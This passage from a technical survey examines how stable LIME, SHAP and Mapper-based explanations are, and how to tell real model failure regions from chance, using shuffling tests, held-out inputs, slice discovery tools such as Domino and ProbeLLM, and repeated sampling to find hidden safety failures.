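where E(x) is the list of scores for x. They also added random noise to images of handwritten digits. The classifier's probabilities barely changed, but LIME's explanations changed dramatically. Over all their experiments, methods that alter the input, such as LIME and SHAP, were less stable than methods based on the model's gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes with each feature. However, LIME gives different scores even for an unchanged input, and dividing that difference by a very small distance produces a large ratio. Unless both explanations use the same random draws, the measure mixes up the two effects.

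Some sensitivity to the input is also correct. In the nine-input example, the probability of the true class rises by 0.25 from position 3 to position 4 and falls by 0.25 from position 4 to position 5. If it changes evenly between positions, its local slope is positive just left of position 4 and negative just right of it, so an explanation that stayed the same across that point would be wrong. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that it isn't obvious how robust an explanation should be when the model itself isn't robust.

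Different methods can also disagree about the same prediction, sometimes because they measure different things. Some report the gradient, while others approximate the gradient times the feature's value. If the value is 0, the product is 0 even when the gradient is large. More runs would not remove this kind of disagreement.

### How large the variation is

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures of how consistent LIME's explanations are across repeated runs on one input. The Variables Stability Index is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over pairs of runs. If two runs each select seven features and share five, the pair scores 71%. The Coefficients Stability Index is based on whether the confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap between runs.

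One study ran LIME ten times on a loan applicant's prediction, selecting seven of 20 features each time. The explanations agreed when the settings were well chosen, but were completely different between runs when the kernel width and the penalty on the coefficients were poorly chosen. The study's index of agreement between the selected features needs a comparison with chance, since two random selections of seven features out of 20 would share 35% of their features on average. Its index of overlap between the coefficients' confidence intervals can be high simply because the intervals are wide.

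Many recent studies compare the order of the features instead. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines LIME's consistency as the average rank correlation between pairs of runs, which is 1 if every run puts the features in the same order. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people and found a median correlation of 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and measured agreement on the ten highest-scoring patches of each image. It reports a Kendall's W of 0.889, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.88.

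These figures are high, so LIME's explanations are not arbitrary at such settings. However, Patel's comparison favours SHAP, because Kernel SHAP used about 60,000 predictions and LIME used 5,000. The Kernel SHAP total comes from evaluating 1,500 of the 4,096 possible combinations, each filled in from 40 background rows.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, gave both methods the same number of samples and the same background data. They ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four data sets, giving every feature a distribution of scores. The distance between two features' distributions is 1 minus the ratio of their shared area to their combined area. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair of distributions is at least 0.9 apart.

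For a random forest, SHAP's value of k was higher than LIME's for every input in the diabetes and customer-churn data. SHAP's scores on those two datasets were practically identical in all 50 runs. The gap was smaller on the heart-disease data, where SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for 74% of inputs and LIME was at least as stable as SHAP for 36%, with ties counted for both. Stability also depends on the type of model. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), LIME's stability scores for two kinds of classifier had a correlation of only about 0.43.

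Conti and colleagues point out that a completely unfaithful method can be perfectly k-stable. A program would achieve this by giving each feature a different made-up score and repeating those scores for every input. A faithful method can also have low k-stability if two features are almost equally important, because their order then changes easily from run to run.

Patel also shows that someone who monitors only feature rankings can miss a change in SHAP scores. He replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three equally wide age bands, so everyone under about 41 was given the age 29.2. He did not change the model. The median change in SHAP's age score was 0.0215, or 59 times its run-to-run variation. Yet the order of the features hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.979, and the top three usually stayed the same.

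For 94% of people, the age score changed by a "large" amount while the predicted class stayed the same. But Patel defines "large" relative to SHAP's own noise, and the cutoff is only about a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability. He also proves that the new scores are exactly those Kernel SHAP would give for the unchanged model with the rounded ages as input. The experiment shows how much a routine choice in data preparation can affect the scores, but it doesn't show that SHAP is unreliable.

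### Building a Mapper graph from explanations

*GALE* (Xenopoulos, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses Mapper to summarize a model's explanations for a whole data set. If the model has eight features, each input has eight explanation scores, which serve as its coordinates. The filter is the model's predicted probability, so a node contains inputs with similar predictions and similar explanations. *GALE* compares two explainers by the bottleneck distance between their graphs' persistence diagrams, which measures how much the graphs' branches and loops differ.

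Xenopoulos and colleagues choose Mapper's settings with a bootstrap. For each combination of resolution, overlap and linking distance, they resample the explanations 100 times and rebuild the graph each time. They then record the 95th percentile of two measures across the rebuilt graphs: the bottleneck distance from the original graph and the number of separate pieces. They use a greedy search to look for a combination that keeps both values low, but say that it may not find the best one.

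Their stability test ran LIME 30 times on each of eight data sets, seven of them artificial. For each run, they built one graph with tuned settings and another with fixed settings of 15 intervals, 30% overlap and a linking distance of 0.3 times the range of the explanations. They summed each run's distances to the other 29 and report the average of these sums. For the diabetes data (768 patients, eight features), this average was 0.38 with tuned settings and 2.70 with fixed ones. The table divides the reported values by 29 to give the average distance between two runs.

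| Data | Distance, tuned | Distance, fixed | Pieces, tuned | Pieces, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | 0.000 | 0.029 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Circles | 0.065 | 0.088 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Corners | 0.042 | 0.056 | 9.0 | 14.6 |
| Linearly separable | 0.000 | 0.000 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Toy | 0.001 | 0.000 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Toy with opposite signs | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Toy with interactions | 0.006 | 0.000 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
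| Diabetes | 0.013 | 0.093 | 4.3 | 36.4 |

Distances here are in units of predicted probability, so 0.013 is a small change of a little over one percentage point. The sevenfold improvement on the diabetes data shows that the settings matter a great deal, but on two of the toy data sets the fixed settings gave the more stable graphs. The longer preprint, *Topological Representations of Local Explanations*, notes in response that those graphs also had more pieces.

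The number of pieces isn't independent evidence, because the search was designed to keep it low. The result on distance is somewhat better evidence, because the search selected for stability when the inputs are resampled, while the test measured stability when LIME is rerun. But a coarse graph does well on both, as the single interval did for the nine inputs, and Xenopoulos and colleagues don't report which settings the search chose. The fixed settings were also a weak baseline on the diabetes data, where they broke the graph into 36 pieces.

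They also don't report how much LIME's scores varied over the 30 runs. A stable graph is unsurprising if the scores hardly changed. If they changed a lot, the graph either captured something the noise didn't affect or was too coarse to show the changes.

### What a distance of zero means

Xenopoulos and colleagues also compared LIME with SHAP on 14 data sets. The distance between them was 0.00 on ten data sets, 0.01 on two, and 0.08 and 0.12 on the remaining two, which were both artificial. They interpret this as strong consensus between the methods, but there are good reasons to doubt that interpretation.

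Both graphs use the same filter, the predicted probabilities, on the same inputs. If neither graph has branches or loops, each is a line from the lowest probability to the highest, and the bottleneck distance between the two lines is close to zero, whatever scores produced them.

Mapper graphs also don't depend on which feature is which, because Mapper uses only the distances between explanations. Suppose an explainer gives three loan applicants these scores for income and age: (0.4, 0.1), (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.0). If the two columns are swapped, so that age gets income's scores and income gets age's, the distances between the applicants stay the same, and so does the Mapper graph. An explainer that attributes predictions mainly to income and one that attributes them mainly to age can therefore have a bottleneck distance of zero. Xenopoulos and colleagues want a comparison that doesn't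 depend on the scale or number of the scores. The graph provides that, but only by discarding the information about which feature got which score, which is what most readers want from an explanation.

The diabetes results suggest the same problem. The distance between LIME and SHAP was 0.00, less than the 0.013 average distance between two runs of LIME, even with tuned settings. On the circles data, the distance between the two methods was 0.12, and two runs of LIME differed by about half that much.

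The graphs do reflect some real differences between explanations. Xenopoulos and colleagues made 20 artificial data sets in which an input belonged to class 1 if any of its five features was zero. They explained the predictions with three methods and five baselines, or reference inputs. A baseline of all zeros is a bad choice here because it treats the one informative value as neutral. With that baseline, all three methods gave graphs that were clearly different from the others and more scattered. In another test, only four of six features mattered. The graphs were identical when LIME could use four, five or six features, and different when it could use only two or three.

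Explainable boosting machines, models that provide their own feature scores, had distances of up to 0.45 from LIME and SHAP, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a filter that runs from 0 to 1. But Xenopoulos and colleagues trained both a neural network and a boosting machine on each data set. If LIME and SHAP explained the network, as seems likely, the difference may come from the models rather than the explanations.

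A small bottleneck distance is therefore weak evidence that two explainers agree, and a large one is a reason to look more closely. Comparing their two lists of scores for each input, for example by rank correlation, tests agreement directly. Xenopoulos and colleagues say that GALE "sheds no light on what are the correct explanations".

### Mountaineer

In *MOUNTAINEER*, Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues add an interactive display to GALE and use Carrière and colleagues' rule to set Mapper's overlap and linking distance. The rule can also set the resolution, but only if the filter changes smoothly from point to point. They can't assume this, so they pick the number of intervals that is most stable under a bootstrap. The theorem behind the rule requires the same smooth filter, although they say their strategy has theoretical guarantees. In practice, their strategy is faster than GALE's search,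 taking 14 seconds instead of 22 minutes to find the settings for LIME explanations of 9,871 credit applications.

Solunke and colleagues did not rerun the explainers to measure stability, but their two case studies show how much can be learned from a graph's shape. In the first, they compared explanations of a neural network that predicts whether credit applicants will repay. The graphs for LIME, Kernel SHAP and three other methods were lines without branches or loops. The explanations were also similar, since all five methods gave the most importance to the same four features. But Solunke and colleagues had to look at the scores to learn this, because the graphs alone could not have shown it.

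Two gradient methods gave graphs with loops. Vanilla Gradient's graph had one loop, and the applicants on its two sides differed mainly in how recently someone had checked their credit. Recent checks had a high score, while older ones hardly mattered. SmoothGrad's graph had three loops, all with the same cause, so the two methods largely agreed despite the different loop counts. The split between the five methods and these two also fits earlier theoretical work, which found that the five approximate the gradient times the input and the other two approximate the gradient.

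The second case study compares six models that predict employment from census data on 159,299 adults in New York state. Four of the graphs had a branch of mostly young, unmarried men with little schooling. Almost all of them were unemployed, but logistic regression classified them as employed. Another branch, in one model's graph, contained young people with cognitive difficulties, so Solunke and colleagues calculated the error rates for everyone with such difficulties. Among those who had jobs, the models classified between 74% and about 95% as unemployed.

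This finding is useful for an audit and doesn't depend on the graph being stable, because anyone can recalculate the error rates without Mapper. A simple table of errors for each value of each feature would have shown the same problem, but someone would have had to think of making it.

### Why the two kinds of stability are hard to compare

LIME and Mapper are sensitive to different changes. If an analyst runs both again on the same model and data, LIME's scores change, but a Mapper graph of the inputs stays the same as long as its clustering involves no randomness. If the analyst draws a new sample of test inputs, the Mapper graph changes, but LIME's explanation of an input that is still in the sample doesn't have to. A graph built from explanations, like GALE's, can change in both cases.

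The numbers also measure different things and cannot be converted into each other. A rank correlation of 0.944 describes the order of the features for one person, while a bottleneck distance of 0.013 describes how far a graph's branches and loops moved for a whole data set.

Summaries of many inputs also tend to be more stable than single explanations, whether or not they use topology. Suppose each patient's score for blood pressure varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently of the other patients' scores. The average over 768 patients then has a standard deviation of 0.05/√768, or roughly 0.002, about 28 times smaller. A Mapper graph doesn't necessarily benefit in the same way, because a single input can connect two nodes and the bottleneck distance measures only the worst mismatch.

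The natural comparisons for a Mapper graph are therefore other summaries of a whole data set. The simplest is the average size of each feature's score. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME, which selects a small set of inputs whose explanations together represent the model's behaviour. *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (Hill, Bone and colleagues, 2025) measures how varied a method's explanations are across a data set, from identical for every input to different for each. Comparing a Mapper graph with these would show whether it is unusually stable for a summary of a whole data set, which a comparison with one patient's LIME scores can't show.

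### What a fair test would look like

A fair comparison uses both methods for the same task, such as finding which inputs belong to the same failure region. Local explanations can do this for the nine inputs. The probability of the true class rises with position at inputs 0 and 1 and falls at inputs 7 and 8, so the sign of the local slope separates the two pairs of errors, as the Mapper graph does. Both results depend on the settings. If LIME's kernel is so wide that all nine inputs count equally, the slope is zero everywhere and the two pairs merge, as they do in the Mapper graph at a linking distance of 6.

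On real data, the test could run as follows.

1. Train one model, keep it fixed, and use the same definition of a failure region for all methods.
2. Find the regions with a Mapper graph of the model's embeddings, with a Mapper graph of its LIME or SHAP explanations, and by ordinary clustering of the same explanations. If the last two are equally stable, the graph adds no stability of its own.
3. Apply the same changes to every method: 30 random seeds, then 100 resamples of the test inputs, then an equal number of settings from a grid declared in advance. Report the three results separately, because a method may pass one and fail another.
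4. Compare the inputs in the regions. If one region has 20 inputs, its closest match in another run has 25, and they share 15, the overlap is 15 out of 30, or 50%. Large regions overlap by chance, and two random halves of a data set already score about 33%, so the result needs a comparison with random regions of the same sizes.
5. Measure the regions' error rates on inputs that played no part in finding them. Otherwise a method could win by returning the same uninformative groups every time.

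All of this can be done with ordinary computing resources. Kernel SHAP took Patel about 2.5 seconds per explanation, so 30 runs on 768 patients would take about 16 hours on one machine. The resamples could reuse the same explanations.

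## How can a real failure region be told from an artefact?

A failure region can appear under every choice of filter, cover and clustering and still be a coincidence. All the graphs in a sweep contain the same errors, so if a few errors happen to lie close together, most settings will show them together.

### How many failing nodes chance produces

Suppose a Mapper graph has 200 nodes with ten inputs each, and the model gets 10% of its inputs wrong completely at random. The probability that a particular node contains exactly k errors is

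C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of ten. Adding these probabilities up gives the following figures.

| Errors in a node | Probability for one node | Expected number among 200 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26.4% | 53 |
| 3 or more | 7.0% | 14 |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 2.6 |
| 5 or more | 0.16% | 0.3 |

Chance alone should produce two or three nodes with four errors, even though such nodes fail at four times the average rate. If the nodes share no inputs, the probability of at least one such node is about 92%. A cutoff of twice the average is far too low for nodes this small, since it would flag about 53 of them by chance. The same cutoff works much better for large nodes. With 20 nodes of 100 inputs each, chance would lift a node to twice the average in only about one graph in 25.

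Mapper nodes share inputs, which makes chance failures more likely to occur in neighbouring nodes. The expected number of failing nodes stays the same, because expected values add even when nodes are dependent. Suppose the 200 nodes form a chain and each shares five inputs with the next. If one node has four or more errors, the probability that a given neighbour does too is about 18%, instead of 1.3%. The standard deviation of the number of failing nodes rises from 1.6 to 1.8, and the expected number of adjacent failing pairs rises from 0.03 to about 0.5. Two adjacent failing nodes may therefore reflect the same errors counted twice, rather than two pieces of evidence for a failure region.

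### Shuffling the errors

In a real graph the nodes differ in size and overlap irregularly, so the formula no longer applies. An auditor can find out what chance would produce by shuffling:

1. Measure something about the failure regions in the real graph, such as the number of errors in the largest one.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the inputs, so that the total number of errors stays the same but their positions are random.
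3. Find the failure regions again by the same definition and take the same measurement.
4. Repeat this 999 times. If 30 of the shuffled results are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (30 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 3.1%.

The number of regions is a poor choice for step 1. A model whose errors all come from one real weakness may have a single large region, while shuffled errors produce several small ones.

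Each shuffled data set must also go through every step the real one did. If error is part of the filter, the errors help to determine the nodes, so the auditor must rebuild the graph after every shuffle. In the worked example, the graph of the nine inputs has two nodes in which every answer is wrong. If we shuffle the probabilities and rebuild the graph, at least 95% of arrangements give two or more such nodes, because this filter guarantees all-wrong nodes and the wrong inputs rarely all lie side by side. If we instead keep the graph and move only the four wrong answers, just 3 of the 126 possible arrangements (2.4%) give two such nodes, which misleadingly looks like good evidence of a pattern.

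The number of clusters the four errors form is a better measurement here. The errors form one or two clusters in 51 of the 126 arrangements (40%), so the two failure regions in the example could easily be a coincidence.

The same rule applies to a search over settings. Loughrey and colleagues found high-survival regions by searching 3,000 graphs built with random filters, so a test of those regions would have to shuffle the survival outcomes and repeat the whole search many times. They give no significance test and leave a check on a second group of patients to later work.

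Shuffling also tests a rather weak claim, that the errors have nothing to do with the map. If a model is worse at algebra than at geometry, almost any map that separates the two will pass. To test whether the map reveals more than the topic, an auditor should shuffle errors only among questions on the same topic. If a language model answered each question several times, the shuffle has to keep all the answers to one question together, because they are not independent.

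### Testing a region on new inputs

A stronger test is to collect new inputs that belong to the suspected region and measure the model's error rate on them. Suppose a node had four errors among ten inputs, and the auditor tests 50 new ones. If the region's true error rate is the average 10%, the probability of ten or more errors is about 2.5%. If the true rate is 30%, the probability is about 96%. Fifty inputs are therefore enough to tell these two cases apart. Even for a real failure region, the new error rate will usually be lower than the old one, because the auditor picked the region for a high error rate that was partly due to chance.

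A Mapper graph has no built-in rule for placing new inputs, so the auditor has to fix one before seeing the new results. One simple rule puts a new input in the region if the nearest old input, by distance between embeddings, is in it. The rule must not use the model's error on the new input, even when the graph's filter uses error. If an input could enter the region only when the model got it wrong, the region's error rate on new inputs would be 100% by definition.

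The nearest-neighbour rule also reduces labelling. If the region held ten of 2,000 inputs, the auditor may have to screen about 10,000 new inputs to find 50 that belong to it, but has to label only those 50 with correct answers. Alternatively, someone can describe the region in words and write new inputs that fit the description. If the model does well on those, either the region was a coincidence or the description missed what its inputs have in common.

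Adding a few new inputs to the nine would settle the question that shuffling could not. If the probability changes evenly between neighbouring positions, the model gets every new input between 0 and 1 or between 7 and 8 wrong.

### Plain clustering, Spotlight and Domino

The simplest way to find groups of errors without Mapper is to cluster the embeddings and calculate each cluster's error rate. Another way is to cluster only the errors. In the example, single linkage at distance 1 groups the four wrong inputs into {0,1} and {7,8}, the same two regions that the Mapper graph shows.

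Researchers call this kind of search slice discovery, where a slice is a group of inputs with something in common. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) searches a network's last layer for one compact region with a high average loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are). An input at distance r from the region's centre gets the weight 1 − τr², or zero if that is negative. The method adjusts the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum of about 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data. It then reduces the losses inside that region and searches for the next one.

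For a network that classified faces by gender, the first three regions contained faces in profile, young children, and faces in shadow or partly hidden. For a model that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the first region contained reviews in Spanish. The model was trained only on English sentences and consistently classified the Spanish reviews as negative.

d'Eon and colleagues compared their method with a plain clustering that fits bell-shaped clusters to the embeddings. On three of four data sets, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster, and on the fourth two smaller clusters had a higher loss. But the spotlight search used the losses while the clustering did not, and d'Eon and colleagues scored both on the data they had searched. A spotlight would probably beat most clusters even if someone had shuffled the losses first. The Spanish reviews are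 convincing for a different reason, which is that the model's training explains why it should fail on them.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) used separate data to find weak slices and to score the results. They set up 1,235 tests, each with a known slice of inputs on which the model was weak. They created the weakness by making one kind of input rare in the training data, linking the correct answer to an irrelevant feature, or giving some inputs wrong labels. Their method, *Domino*, fits bell-shaped clusters jointly to the embeddings, the true labels and the predictions, so that each cluster tends to contain one type of error. They fitted the clusters on one set of inputs, then checked on another whether the ten inputs that best fitted a cluster belonged to the known slice.

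Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The score counts only the best-matching cluster for each slice, so it doesn't fall when a method also reports clusters that reflect no real weakness. An auditor would have to investigate those clusters too.

In their tests on trained image classifiers, embeddings from general-purpose image models did nearly 15 percentage points better than the classifier's own activations, which most Mapper studies of neural networks use. The gap was much smaller where the classifier had learned to rely on an irrelevant feature. In those cases, sorting the images by true label and predicted label worked better than Domino's clustering. This sorting takes minutes, so it is worth trying before building any graph.

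### ErrorMap and ProbeLLM

Newer tools use one language model to analyse another's errors. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, group errors by what went wrong instead of by where the inputs lie. A language model reads each wrong answer alongside the reference answer and, where available, correct answers from other models. It gives the first major mistake a short label, and further steps sort the labels into categories. The method produced 17 categories from about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 data sets. The most common were logical reasoning errors and omissions of required elements, such as ignoring part of the question.

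The categories covered 95.2% of the errors. When a second language model was given an error's assigned category and a random alternative, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This is a lenient test, since guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often easy to reject. Both figures measure the labelling, not whether a model makes the same mistakes on new inputs.

ErrorMap also analyses only the wrong answers of the models it audits, so it can't give an error rate for any kind of input. If a model made 50 counting mistakes, the result would be the same whether it had faced 60 counting tasks or 6,000. ErrorMap could still help to check a failure region found with a Mapper graph. If the errors in the region are of ten unrelated kinds, they are less likely to have a common cause.

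*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes new test questions and concentrates them where the audited model fails. One part of the search tries new topics, and another writes variations on earlier questions. A language model with access to Python and web search writes the questions and checks the reference answers. The program then clusters the failures, using both the question and a description of the error, and has a language model describe each cluster. For contrast, that model also receives questions that the audited model answered correctly, taken from just outside the cluster.

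With 100 ProbeLLM attempts on each of five benchmarks, error rates for 12 models ranged from 31% to 90%. The search targets failures, so these are not the models' usual error rates. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 240 clustered failures from the original benchmarks formed 4 clusters, while about the same number from ProbeLLM formed 19. For the five models with published figures, between 32% and 51% of the failures fitted no cluster. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the reference answers correct, so some of the failures may be right answers marked against a wrong reference.

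Huang and colleagues also varied the clustering settings. Among pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting, the average pair did so under 55% to 82% of settings, depending on the model. They describe this as largely stable, although for the model with the lowest figure, the average pair did not share a cluster under almost half of the settings.

In one study, models with higher error rates had more clusters, which the researchers took as a sign that those models fail in more diverse ways. But such models also have more failures to cluster. In another comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo failed on 75% of questions and had 16 clusters, while GPT-5.2 failed on 29% and had 5. That is roughly five clusters per 100 failures for GPT-3.5-turbo and four for GPT-5.2, so most of the drop could come from the smaller number of failures.

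ProbeLLM's questions are new but don't independently test its clusters, because the search used earlier failures to choose them and only the questions the model got wrong enter a cluster. The main results don't include an error rate for each finished cluster on a further set of questions. Measuring that rate would be a natural last step, since the tool can already write the questions.

### Failures that a short test misses

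Chance can also make a failing region look clean. If a language model has a 2% chance of failing a question on each run, it will pass five runs in a row about 90% of the time, but 150 in a row only about 5% of the time.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tried to predict which prompts have such hidden failures. They gave two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark and had another language model judge whether each answer was unsafe. They collected five answers per prompt, then 150 more in a separate run. Qwen passed all five tries on 4,923 prompts, but failed at least once in the second run on 790 of these (16.0%). Gemma passed all five on 5,610 prompts and later failed at least once on 214 of them (3.8%).

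They then trained a program on the five-answer results to rank prompts by risk, using the prompts' embeddings and 35 features of their wording. The program ranked each prompt without training on the results for that prompt or any other with the same intent. Among the prompts that had passed all five tries, the tenth ranked riskiest had a hidden failure rate of 40.8% for Qwen (2.54 times the average) and 7.1% for Gemma (1.87 times).

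This is a real forecast, since the ranking didn't use the 150 answers. But they were new answers to the same prompts, so, as Broadwater and Broadwater acknowledge, the study doesn't show that the ranking would work on prompts from other sources.

The judge's labels are another source of doubt, because they matched a human's on only 80% of 200 answers. One false alarm among a prompt's 150 answers is enough to make it look like a hidden failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, about 14% of perfectly safe prompts would appear to have a hidden failure. The total of 3.8% for Gemma means the judge must have made fewer false alarms than that on its answers, but the program may partly have learned which prompts have answers the judge mislabels.

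### What do the edges add?

Broadwater and Broadwater also tried features from a graph that links each prompt to its 20 nearest neighbours. This allows a comparison between using a graph and using only embeddings, although the graph isn't a Mapper graph. The table shows the hidden failure rate in the top tenth of each ranking, as a multiple of the average.

| Information used | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
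| Embedding and wording | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| The same, plus graph features and benchmark categories | 2.50 | 2.06 |
| Graph features alone | 2.24 | 1.26 |
| Share of the 20 nearest prompts that had failed | 2.31 | 1.82 |

Adding the graph features and categories made no real difference for Qwen. For Gemma, it raised the number of hidden failures found from 40 to 44, a small gain that could have come from the categories. The method in the last row uses only a list of neighbours, with no trained program or graph, and it did almost as well as the best methods. Broadwater and Broadwater conclude that their results don't show that explicit graph structure is necessary.

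Edges may be more useful for merging failing nodes than for predicting failures prompt by prompt. Stringham and colleagues used them to merge nodes, and their method scored somewhat higher than IntegrAI, which has no graph. But the two methods also form clusters and write descriptions differently, so we can't attribute the higher score to the edges.

A reasonable argument for edges is that they could show which clusters belong to the same high-loss region, since d'Eon and colleagues found that plain clustering tended to split such a region across several clusters. In Mapper, however, the cover causes many of the splits, so the edges are partly undoing splits that plain clustering of all the inputs would not have made.

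Edges also show what surrounds a region, which Loughrey and colleagues use when they require a region to differ from its neighbours. But one could also find a cluster's neighbours by measuring its distance to other clusters, and ProbeLLM finds successes near failures without any edges.

An experiment could measure what the edges of a Mapper graph contribute by keeping the nodes fixed and merging failing nodes in three ways: along the real edges, by the distance between their centres, and along the same number of random edges. It would then compare the error rates of the resulting regions on new inputs, with the total size of the regions held equal. If merging by distance did as well as merging along the real edges, the edges would be useful mainly for display.

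### Where nobody has tested the model

None of these methods can find a failure among inputs that nobody tried. Stringham and colleagues point out that no later step can discover a failure pattern that has no examples in the data set. The nine inputs provide no information about position 20, and a Mapper graph doesn't show a blank area there because it represents only the inputs in the data set. ProbeLLM can go beyond an existing data set, but only to questions that its language model generates and that have a checkable answer.

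A model's error rate in a node is uncertain when the node contains few test inputs. If a model gets all ten inputs in a node right, its true error rate there could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With no errors in 100 inputs, the limit falls to about 3%.
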